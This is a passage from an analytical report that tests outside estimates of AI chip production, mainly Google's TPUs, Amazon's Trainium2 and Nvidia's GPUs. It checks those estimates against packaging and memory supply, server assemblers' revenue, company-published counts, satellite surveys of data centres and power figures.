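The calculation includes the yield because a failed package wastes its space on the wafer and the logic and memory already attached to it. The table shows the results for 2025.

| Component | World supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers | Used by TPUs |
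|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | about 3.8 million wafers | 10% | under 3% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 640,000 wafers | 87% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | 90% | 8% |

TSMC's revenue by process is the best documented of the three supply figures, but it rules out almost no estimates of AI chip production, because Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers' AI chips combined. Packaging gives the lowest upper limit on the number of TPUs.

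### How low is the ceiling?

For all of 2025, the ceiling was about twice Epoch's TPU count. Doubling the count would have raised the four designers' use of packaging from 87% to 100%, leaving none for anyone else. Memory use would have risen to 98%.

The ceiling was much lower around the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The midpoints of the analysts' reports imply a capacity of about 129,000 wafers for that first quarter, which leaves about 1,300 unused, far fewer than the roughly 17,000 needed to double TPU production. Epoch's totals for 2025 imply roughly 30 TPUs per wafer, so the unused capacity could have produced about 39,000 more TPUs.

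However, the analysts report capacity as ranges. At the high end, capacity in that quarter was about 137,500 wafers, enough for 300,000 more TPUs than Epoch estimates. At the low end, it was 120,000 wafers, fewer than Epoch's chip counts require, so at least one of those counts would have to be too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the annual totals as more reliable than the quarterly ones, which also depend on when each chip went through packaging.

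Even the annual figure varies with the assumptions. In another version of its model, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic 16 weeks before the sale instead of 10, and estimates that the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 was above 90%. If TPUs still accounted for 13%, the remaining capacity was enough for at most 77% more TPUs.

The ceiling also applies to the four designers' combined total, so a larger TPU count can fit under it if another designer's count is too high. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used about 58.5% of packaging in 2025. If Nvidia actually used a tenth less than that, the difference would have been enough for 45% more TPUs.

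### A check in one direction

Epoch calculates component demand from its own chip sales estimates, which for TPUs start from Broadcom's revenue. Comparing that demand with supply can therefore reveal a count that is too high, but it can easily miss one that is too low, because any missing TPUs are included in "Other", the supply that Epoch cannot assign to the four designers.

"Other" also contains unused capacity, chips from other designers and errors in the model. In the last quarter of 2024 it included about $2.65 billion of memory, more than a third of the world's supply. Epoch AI attributes much of this to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect in December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million memory stacks to China that month, which Epoch values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Without reports of the stockpiling,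 an outsider could have mistaken this memory for evidence of uncounted AI chips.

Analysts' own estimates of packaging use are a better test for missing TPUs, as long as the analysts did not start from Broadcom's revenue. Global Semi Research estimated that Google's chips used about 80,000 packaging wafers in 2025, almost the same as Epoch's estimate of 81,000. JP Morgan estimated that all of Broadcom's custom chips together used 96,000 wafers in 2025 and 70,000 in 2024, when Epoch's figure for TPUs was 51,000.

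Some of the difference may come from chips that Broadcom made for Meta, which accounted for up to 12% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2024. If Meta's chips took the same share of the wafers, JP Morgan's figure for Google would be about 62,000 wafers, still a fifth more than Epoch's. At the same number of chips per wafer, Google would have bought about 2.7 million TPUs that year instead of 2.2 million. JP Morgan has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

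### Chips made but not yet sold

Unsold chips also use packaging and memory, so an estimator who counts only sales will overestimate how many more TPUs could be made. Epoch AI therefore adds an estimate of Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. In January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished products.

Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch estimates the number of chips in stock by dividing the inventory's value by the production cost per chip. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they would appear in the accounts as $2.4 billion. Dividing that by a selling price of $25,000 would give fewer than 100,000 chips.

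Inventories also offer a test of the bill-of-materials method that Epoch uses for TPUs. When the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch divided this by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports had given. This supports Epoch's estimates of production costs but does not test the margin that Broadcom adds to a TPU.

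Epoch has no equivalent figure for TPUs because Google's manufacturing partners hold the chips until they ship, so it estimates late-2025 production from the sales it expected in early 2026. Epoch warns that it probably understates Google's use of components, especially memory bought before packaging. If so, the ceiling on TPU sales is lower than the table suggests.

### Who builds the servers?

Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, has confirmed that it works on TPU systems and is expanding its US factories to support Google's production of them there, according to its announcement in I-Connect007's *Celestica Announces Q4, FY 2025 Financial Results*. Celestica's *2025 Annual Report* lists Google, Amazon and Meta among the company's customers. Three customers accounted for 32%, 14% and 12% of its $12.4 billion revenue, or about $4.0 billion, $1.7 billion and $1.5 billion, but the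 report does not identify which customer accounted for which share.

Even if Google was the largest, the $4.0 billion would be a poor measure of TPU servers, because Celestica also sells network switches to cloud companies. Communications equipment brought in 57% of its revenue in 2025, while servers and storage brought in 17%, or about $2.1 billion. Google paid Broadcom roughly $12 billion for TPUs in fiscal 2025. Even if all of Celestica's server and storage revenue came from TPU servers, it could have included the price of less than a fifth of those TPUs. Either other companies assembled most of the TPUs, or Google supplied the chips and Celestica left their value out of its revenue. Celestica says some customers supply particular components themselves.

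Celestica's server and storage revenue fell by about 16% in 2025, while Broadcom's AI revenue rose by 64%. According to AllMind AI's *CLS Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, Celestica's third-quarter server and storage revenue was 24% lower than a year earlier because a large cloud customer was changing the technology in one of its AI programmes. Counterpoint Research reported that Broadcom's AI revenue grew by 63% in its third quarter, which ended in early August. An estimator who assumed that the unnamed customer was Google, and that its orders tracked TPU purchases, would have inferred that TPU purchases fell during a boom.

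Celestica was growing quickly too. Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026) put the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $5.83 billion, 83% more than a year before. That total covers switches and aerospace electronics as well as AI servers.

For Amazon's Trainium, the evidence about assemblers comes mainly from the trade press. DIGITIMES's *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* reported that Amazon was moving servers with its newest chip into volume production and that Taiwanese companies would supply assembly, cooling and slide rails. Analysts often link two of those companies, Wiwynn and Accton, to Trainium, but Wiwynn's results for the first three quarters of 2026 don't mention Amazon or Trainium. Amazon is also a customer of Celestica, so no assembler's revenue can serve as a proxy for a single company's chips.

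Taiwanese companies are still useful for timing, because they publish their revenue every month. Wiwynn's sales for October 2026 were public weeks before Broadcom was due to report on the same month. Lee and Li used February's figures this way in *AWS ASIC servers enter mass production in 2Q26, lifting Taiwan ODM outlook*, reporting that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron had all grown by double-digit percentages, with AI servers playing a central role. However, monthly totals combine sales of servers to many customers, including servers with Nvidia chips.

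### What an assembler counts as revenue

The same server can add very different amounts to an assembler's revenue, depending on who buys the parts. Suppose a server contains four AI chips at $12,000 each and $10,000 of other parts. The assembler charges $2,000 per server for its work, which costs it $1,000. It builds 10,000 servers, containing 40,000 chips.

| Arrangement | Revenue per server | Total revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
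|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer supplies all the parts | $2,000 | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| The customer supplies only the chips | $12,000 | $120 million | $10 million | 8% |
| The assembler buys and resells everything | $60,000 | $600 million | $10 million | 2% |

The number of chips is the same in every row, but the highest revenue is 30 times the lowest. If the assembler moved from the last arrangement to the first and built 20% more servers, its revenue would fall by 96%. In the last arrangement, $480 million of the assembler's revenue covers chips that the chip seller has already recorded as revenue, so adding the two companies' revenues would count those chips twice.

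A milder change of this kind happened at Wiwynn in April 2026, when it began buying memory for some customers as their agent and stopped counting that memory as revenue. Wiwynn (2026) reported that April's revenue was 16% lower than March's, a fall of about NT$16 billion (New Taiwan dollars), although it had shipped more server racks. If the racks were otherwise similar, the memory excluded from April's revenue was worth at least NT$16 billion.

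Gross profit is less sensitive to this change. According to Wiwynn's *Investors* (2026), revenue rose by less than 1% from the first quarter to the second, while gross profit rose by 23%. But gross profit does not measure shipments exactly either. In its second-quarter results, Wiwynn (2026) attributed part of its margin improvement to engineering fees for a new product, which customers pay regardless of how many servers they later order.

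Year-on-year comparisons will be unreliable until April 2027, because the earlier months include memory that the later ones leave out. In October 2026 Wiwynn's revenue was 81% higher than a year before. The business probably grew faster than that, since the 2025 figure still included all the memory. Rising component prices, however, would make growth look faster than it was by increasing the revenue from each server.

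### Marvell and Alchip

Marvell and Alchip, Amazon's design partners on Trainium, reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom earns from custom chips, and their revenue is harder to interpret. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, and Epoch estimates that Amazon received roughly 1.1 million of them in 2025. Those chips would have cost about $4.4 billion in total, but how much of that went to Marvell and Alchip is uncertain.

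Suppose one partner earned $400 million from Trainium in a year. If it sold complete chips for $4,000 each, Amazon received 100,000 chips. If Amazon bought the wafers and memory itself and paid the partner $400 a chip for its services, Amazon received a million. If the money was a fee for designing the next generation, Amazon received no finished chips for it. The partner's revenue could also fall while Trainium production rose, because Amazon can give the next generation to a different firm.

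Packaging has been a better guide to Trainium. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging wafers to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. The forecast fits well with the total Amazon later published. It also included 180,000 Trainium3 chips, but Epoch AI does not use that figure, partly because it was a year old and chips are packaged before they are delivered.

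### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Outsiders know much less about the custom chips of Microsoft and Meta, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If Meta had 500,000 and each equalled a fifth of an H100, a generous assumption, they would amount to 100,000 H100e, or 2% of what Alphabet owned at the end of 2025. Meta's total may be rising, since Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* noted that Hock Tan listed Meta's custom chips among the products with growing shipments. Broadcom did not give the number of chips or their price.

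Microsoft has deployed some Maia chips but has published little about them. The component model gives only a very loose upper limit on Maia production. About 13% of 2025 packaging capacity, or some 84,000 wafers, did not go to the four tracked designers. If all of it had gone to Maia, Microsoft would have used slightly more packaging than Google used for TPUs. Nobody thinks Microsoft made that many chips, but the suppliers' accounts alone do not rule it out.

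## How close have estimates come to the counts companies published?

A company's own chip count is a more direct check on an estimate than its suppliers' accounts. Nvidia published counts for its Hopper and Blackwell chips in late 2025, and Amazon published one for Trainium2 in February 2026. Epoch AI's estimates were within about 15% of Nvidia's counts, but its first estimate for Trainium2 was almost twice Amazon's count. Google has not published a count of its TPUs.

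### The first estimate of Trainium2

Epoch AI started its Trainium estimate from two data centre sites that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. It estimated the number of chips at each site from satellite images and Amazon's statements. Epoch starts from supplier revenue for the TPU, but it could not do so for Trainium because the revenue of Amazon's design partners is a poor guide to the number of chips.

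Epoch's researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, a text they updated in January 2026, expected New Carlisle to have 1 million Trainium2 chips online by 9 January. They put the Mississippi site at about 300,000. They then assumed that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips:

1.3 million ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 million

They settled on 2.5 million, with a plausible range from 2 million to 3 million.

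The evidence for "half" was indirect. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year, so Anthropic had some chips elsewhere. Omdia had estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million custom chips in 2024, though many were probably older, weaker models. But Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in one quarter as the sites came online, which suggested that the sites held more than half of the rented chips. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed more of the chips than Amazon did.

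None of this measured the share, though some of it suggested a share well above half. If 15% of Anthropic's chips were outside the two sites, Anthropic had about 1.53 million chips. If the overall total was 2.5 million, Amazon and its smaller customers would have been using the remaining chips, nearly a million.

Morgan Stanley already had a lower, wafer-based forecast for 2025 of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, or 1.4 million if Amazon also used the wafers intended for Trainium3. You et al. thought this looked too low, because 1.3 million chips already seemed to be at the two sites. In December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that more than 1 million Trainium2 chips were in production, according to iTiger's *Amazon CEO Reveals Over 1 Million Trainium Chips in Production*. This also suggested a lower total, because a company with 2.5 million chips could truthfully have written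 "more than 1 million" but would more likely have written "over 2 million".

In its fourth-quarter results on 5 February 2026, Amazon (2026) described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times that number, and even the bottom of its range was 43% too high. On 23 March, Epoch cut its estimate to 1.4 million. The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4% of Epoch's estimate of the world total.

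Morgan Stanley's forecast came much closer. SemiAnalysis's production estimates suggest that about a fifth of the 1.4 million chips dated from 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025, the number Morgan Stanley had forecast a year earlier. The match is only rough evidence of the forecast's accuracy, since Amazon did not split its total by year and TSMC packages chips some time before Amazon receives them.

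### Where the error came from

Epoch AI later built a model to show what the evidence from the two sites would imply without Amazon's total. It put New Carlisle at 714,000 chips and the Mississippi site at 320,000. It assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The middle of each range gives

1.034 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) = 1.8 million

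The full simulation had a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's 1.4 million falls inside the interval, near the bottom. Epoch published the model after Amazon's announcement and used it only as an illustration, so this was not a successful prediction.

The new model also had almost 300,000 fewer chips at New Carlisle than the January estimate. The original figure of one million may have come from a misreading. When the Indiana campus opened in October 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic's model Claude would be on more than 1 million by the end of the year, for both training and everyday use. The second figure was a total for Claude across all sites, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the number at the campus would pass 1 million, and You and colleagues cited Amazon's million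 as support for their count at New Carlisle. In February 2026 Amazon still listed only "500,000+" chips for Project Rainier. Epoch notes that Amazon often uses the project's name for New Carlisle alone.

How much of the error came from the assumed share therefore depends on how many chips were really at the two sites.

| Count used for New Carlisle | Chips at both sites | Share of Amazon's 1.4 million |
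|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 1.3 million | 93% |
| Epoch AI, later model | 1.03 million | 74% |
| Amazon, February 2026 | at least 820,000 | at least 59% |

The assumed share of about half was too low in every row. If the sites had 1.3 million chips, that explains the whole error. If they had 1.03 million, it explains most of the error, and an overcount at New Carlisle explains the rest. If New Carlisle had barely more than 500,000 chips, the overcount was the bigger mistake.

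The TPU estimate also depends on an assumed share, but an error in that share matters less. Epoch knows Broadcom's total revenue and attributes part of it to Google. If Google's true share of custom-chip revenue in 2025 was 100% instead of 90%, Epoch's count was 10% too low, which is the largest undercount this assumption could cause. For Trainium2, Epoch knew only part of the total and had to scale it up using an assumed share. A smaller assumed share gives a larger total, and no published figure limited how large that total could be.

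### What "landed" might mean

Amazon's count is ambiguous by 10% or more. The number is a minimum, because Jassy said "landed over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Amazon also gave no date for it. Epoch treats it as the count on 5 February, the day of the announcement, rather than at the end of 2025.

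The trade publication Converge Digest changed "landed" to "deployed", which assumes without evidence that the chips were running, not just delivered. Epoch thinks "fully subscribed" suggests that they were running, since customers were using them. Amazon's next quarterly release is slight evidence the other way, because Amazon used "landed" for chips that had arrived over the past year and "deployed" for Nvidia chips it planned to put into service, as if the words meant different things.

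Epoch estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or roughly 3,500 a day. At that rate, if 1.4 million had been delivered by 5 February, Amazon had about 1.27 million at the end of December. If 1.4 million were running on 5 February and chips took a quarter to install, Amazon had received about 1.6 million by the end of December. Epoch keeps 1.4 million as a compromise between the two. Even if installation took two quarters, the total would be only about 1.9 million, so the estimate of 2.5 million is too high under any reasonable meaning of "landed".

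### Amazon's later figures

Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter results that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, more than half of them Trainium. These figures allow a rough second test. The January timeline implies that Amazon received about 1.6 million Trainium2 chips from April to December 2025. At the same pace, it would have received nearly 600,000 more by the end of March, for a total of 2.2 million. That is more than Amazon's figure for all AI chips, including those from Nvidia.

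The revised timeline gives about 1.2 million over the same twelve months, or 58% of 2.1 million, which fits "more than half". But Epoch built that timeline around Amazon's earlier disclosure, so the agreement mostly shows that Amazon's two statements are consistent.

The most recent figure is from October 2026, when Jassy told analysts that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. Amazon landed 2.1 million chips in the year to spring 2026, or one every 15 seconds, so the number it adds each year seems to have grown little. Its compute may have grown much faster, because newer chips are more powerful, but Jassy's figure combines Trainium with Nvidia chips and cannot be converted into H100e.

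### Nvidia's counts

Jensen Huang's counts cover chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model gives totals for the same period.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

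The 3 million figure is half the 6 million Blackwell GPUs shown on Huang's slide because each Blackwell chip contains two dies and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, which it disclosed in small print. Prices and server specifications normally treat the pair as one GPU, so a rack sold as having 72 GPUs would have 144 by the slide's method. Anyone who missed the small print would conclude that Epoch's estimate covered only 42% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A future count from Google could cause the same confusion, since the TPU v7 also has two logic dies.

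Rounding cannot explain the gap, because Epoch's estimate equals about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch adds that the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

Part of the gap probably arose because Epoch assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its 300,000 extra Hopper chips would have cost about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. At the midpoints of Epoch's price ranges, a Blackwell chip costs about $39,000, so the same money would have bought roughly 215,000 of them, a little under half of the missing 460,000. An average Blackwell price of about $36,000 would explain the rest. The average could be that low because Epoch used the prices of the versions sold in large racks, and Nvidia also sells cheaper ones.

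Such errors partly cancel in the total chip count, which is only 2% too low, but they cancel less in total compute because Epoch undercounted the faster generation.

### Prediction or fitting?

The Hopper comparison makes the method look more accurate than it should, because Epoch AI used Nvidia's count to help set the chip prices it assumed. Reported H100 prices were $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024. Epoch chose a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year, and its notes cite Huang's disclosure as one reason for the higher range. Epoch raised its prices again after fixing a bug in January 2026, also to bring its estimate closer to Nvidia's count.

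The adjustment matters because Huang's statement is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. He said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimates from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, 25% more than Huang's count. Epoch gets close to 4 million only with an average price near $30,000. Rounding, server parts or sales of the L40, a lesser chip, might explain the difference, but Epoch has not fully resolved it.

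Epoch mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell in its notes, so the 15% error is probably the better guide to the method's accuracy. But Epoch published its dataset after Huang had given his figures, so this isn't a forecast error.

That estimate also used much better data than Epoch has for the TPU, so a 15% error for the TPU would be a good result.

According to its annual report, the Chinese designer Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025, 409.84% more than the year before, which implies about 25,042 in 2024. Outside analysts had estimated 2024 shipments of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000 units. The figures are close, but the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products. The same report implies that the company sold about 38,900 chips of all kinds in 2024, and Epoch assigns some 13,900 of those to small chips for other devices. The production figure and the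 analysts' estimate can both be right only if nearly all of the small chips came from existing stock.

### Google's statements about the TPU

Google's public statements about the scale of its TPU programme don't include the number of chips it has bought. In September 2026, Google described how it links TPUs across clusters and data centres into systems of up to 1 million chips (Lin, 2026, *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*). That is the number of chips that can work together, and Google could own several times as many.

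The same month, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told a Goldman Sachs conference that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next hyperscaler's, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). Amazon's Trainium is the obvious rival. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs and Amazon had about 940,000 H100e of Trainium2, a ratio of about four to one. The estimate for Google could be half as large and still be consistent with Kurian's claim. He may also have been comparing revenue in 2026, which would be little evidence of how many chips had been bought by the end of 2025.

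### When analysts agree

Google hasn't published a count of its TPUs, so the main support for Epoch AI's estimate is that other analysts get similar figures for Google's spending and for most TPU prices. But anyone estimating Google's payments to Broadcom probably starts from the same reported revenue and remarks by Broadcom's executives. Analysts also read each other's work. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's work for Nvidia's prices, Trainium's cost and growth, Huawei's production and the timing of TPU launches, so one mistake by SemiAnalysis could affect several of Epoch's estimates.

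A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose five analysts estimate the same quantity. Each makes an independent error of about 10%, and all of them share an error of about 20% from a common source. The typical error of their average is

√(0.20² + 0.10²/5) = 0.205, or about 20%

The analysts' estimates differ from each other by only 10% or so. If their errors were independent, the average would be off by about 4%, but the real error is about five times that. Adding more analysts would hardly help, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

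Estimates that agree one year can also differ widely the next. SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein both estimated 450,000 units of the 910B, Huawei's main AI chip of 2024. For the 910C, its successor in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units and Bernstein projected 350,000.

Estimates from analysts who start from different evidence provide better support. For Trainium2, the forecast based on packaging wafers was far more accurate than the estimate based on two sites. This gives more weight to the wafer-based estimates for Google's chips. Global Semi Research's wafer-based estimate matched Epoch's estimate, and JP Morgan's was higher.

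### What a few comparisons show about a 90% interval

If Epoch AI's 90% intervals are accurate, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The intervals usually extend a factor of about 1.5 either way, and both Nvidia counts would fall well inside one that wide.

Amazon's count of 1.4 million falls outside the range of 2 million to 3 million that You and colleagues estimated. They did not call that range a 90% interval, but Epoch's usual width around 2.5 million would have run from about 1.7 million to 3.75 million, which also excludes 1.4 million. If that wider range is treated as a 90% interval and errors follow the lognormal curve that Epoch uses for prices, a miss this large, in either direction, should happen only about once in 50 estimates. Epoch AI did warn that Trainium was the chip it was least confident about.

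Two of the three intervals contained the published count. The table shows how likely such results are for intervals that contain the true value 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, assuming the three comparisons are independent.

| How often the intervals are right | Three hits out of three | Two hits and one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 24% |
| 70% | 34% | 44% |
| 50% | 13% | 38% |

Intervals that are right 70% of the time would produce two hits and a miss less than twice as often as intervals that are right 90% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Three hits would have been weak evidence that they were wide enough. A true rate of 70% would look implausible only after nine hits in a row, which would happen just 4% of the time at that rate.

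The three comparisons are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The Hopper and Blackwell estimates come from the same model and the same accounts, so their errors are linked, and Epoch set the Hopper prices partly to match the published count. Companies also choose what to publish and when. Amazon released its count when it had a fast-growing product to promote, and nobody can test the estimates for chips whose makers publish no counts.

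The comparisons also provide little evidence about the TPU model's accuracy. The accurate estimates came from a revenue model with much better data, and the inaccurate one came from scaling up figures from two sites, which Epoch does not do for Google. So far, Epoch has changed the TPU model only in response to expert comments, as in January 2026.

A count from Google would be a fair test if it gave a date, separated the generations, and made clear whether it covered chips or dies and whether the chips were delivered or running. Epoch keeps revising its dataset, so the comparison would have to use the version published before the count appeared.

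## What do satellite images, power figures and cloud bills show that revenue does not?

Google's chips occupy buildings, use electricity and, when Google rents them out, appear on other companies' cloud bills. Outsiders can estimate compute from any of these without knowing what Broadcom earned or what a TPU costs. Buildings and power are also more direct evidence of installed chips, while revenue can include sales of chips still in storage.

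### From cooling equipment to chips

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the chillers or cooling towers that remove it usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives this as a key reason large AI sites are hard to hide.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. It counts the cooling units at each one and estimates their capacity from their type, size and number of fans, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The next step is

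IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to servers and networking equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Images from different dates show when the roofs went on and the cooling units arrived. Permits are a second source. US authorities normally require one for a data centre's diesel backup generators, and the permit documents give the generators' number and capacity.

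Dividing a building's IT power by the watts each chip needs gives the number of chips it could hold. A TPU v7 needs about 1,700 watts, so a building with 79 megawatts of IT power could hold about 46,000 of them, with the compute of 108,000 H100e.

Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, but Epoch had tuned the model using those same comparisons. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

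Two research groups can also disagree about the same campus. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders would struggle to settle such a disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

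### Colossus and Omaha

Site estimates work best for a company like xAI, which has nearly all its own chips at two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Elon Musk has posted about them repeatedly, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, describes them in its stock market filings. According to company statements, Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, so an estimator hardly needs to work out the number from the cooling equipment in satellite images.

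Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 635,000 H100 equivalents available at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 587,000 to 787,000. Most of the uncertainty is about when a second group of 110,000 Blackwell chips started running at Colossus 2. They were due to start around the end of the year, and Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that some were already running by then.

Google has many more sites, some much older, and its AI chips share them with servers for its other services. An estimator has to infer a lot about a site such as Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three completed buildings there with the same IT power but very different amounts of compute.

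| Building | Estimated start of operation | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 has more than twice the compute of Building 2 because it assumes that Building 3 holds newer chips. Satellite images don't show which TPUs are inside. Epoch AI infers the type from its dataset of chip owners, which for Google depends on the TPU sales model and therefore on Broadcom's revenue. If Building 3 held the same chips as Building 2, the estimate for the whole site would fall from 199,000 H100e to about 136,000.

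The starting dates are also inferences. Epoch dated the opening of Building 3 from a mid-May image that showed only minor work remaining. It lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative".

Chip type also affects how much compute other companies' sites get from their power. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle had more IT power than Colossus 2 in late November 2026 (1,037 megawatts against 946) but less compute (818,000 H100e against 1.11 million). New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2, which delivers less compute per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

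### How much of the world's compute do site datasets cover?

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They relied mainly on company announcements and existing lists, and estimated that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Their coverage of TPUs was especially limited because Google publicised few of its installations.

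Satellite images have since increased the coverage. The 13 American sites in Epoch AI's first satellite survey, in November 2025, had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that suppliers had delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the compute in operation, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total. Epoch AI estimates that total from its chip sales dataset, so if the sales estimates are too low, the survey covers a smaller share of the total than it appears to. Adding up the sites therefore cannot confirm the sales total. The survey also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and may miss many below 100 megawatts, which makes it less complete for Google than for a newcomer like xAI.

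### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Some companies publish their total power capacity, so analysts don't have to find every site. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.6 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Most of its chips came from Nvidia, so Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's fleet matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling.

An H100 needs about 1,454 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. At 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip, the ratio Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, one megawatt supports

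(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 0.001454 + 1 × 0.00209) ≈ 945 H100e

and 1,900 megawatts support about 1.8 million. Epoch's full model, which includes older chips and several uncertainties, has a median of 1.74 million and a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The mix matters a great deal, since the same power would support 1.3 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell.

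CoreWeave's accounts are a good test of the watts-per-chip estimate. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of capacity. That is 1,472 watts per GPU, 1% more than the figure Epoch AI calculates from server specifications.

A larger uncertainty is whether a company's reported gigawatts are facility power or IT power. Facility power includes cooling and other losses as well as IT power. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey have 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, the same ratio would leave 1.46 gigawatts for IT equipment, enough for about 1.4 million H100e. With less efficient cooling, the total could be little more than 1 million.

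Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which is the more common measure in the industry. Epoch also thought the other reading implied surprisingly little compute.

### From cloud bills to chip-hours

OpenAI rents most of its compute, so its bills offer another way to estimate the same fleet:

compute = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

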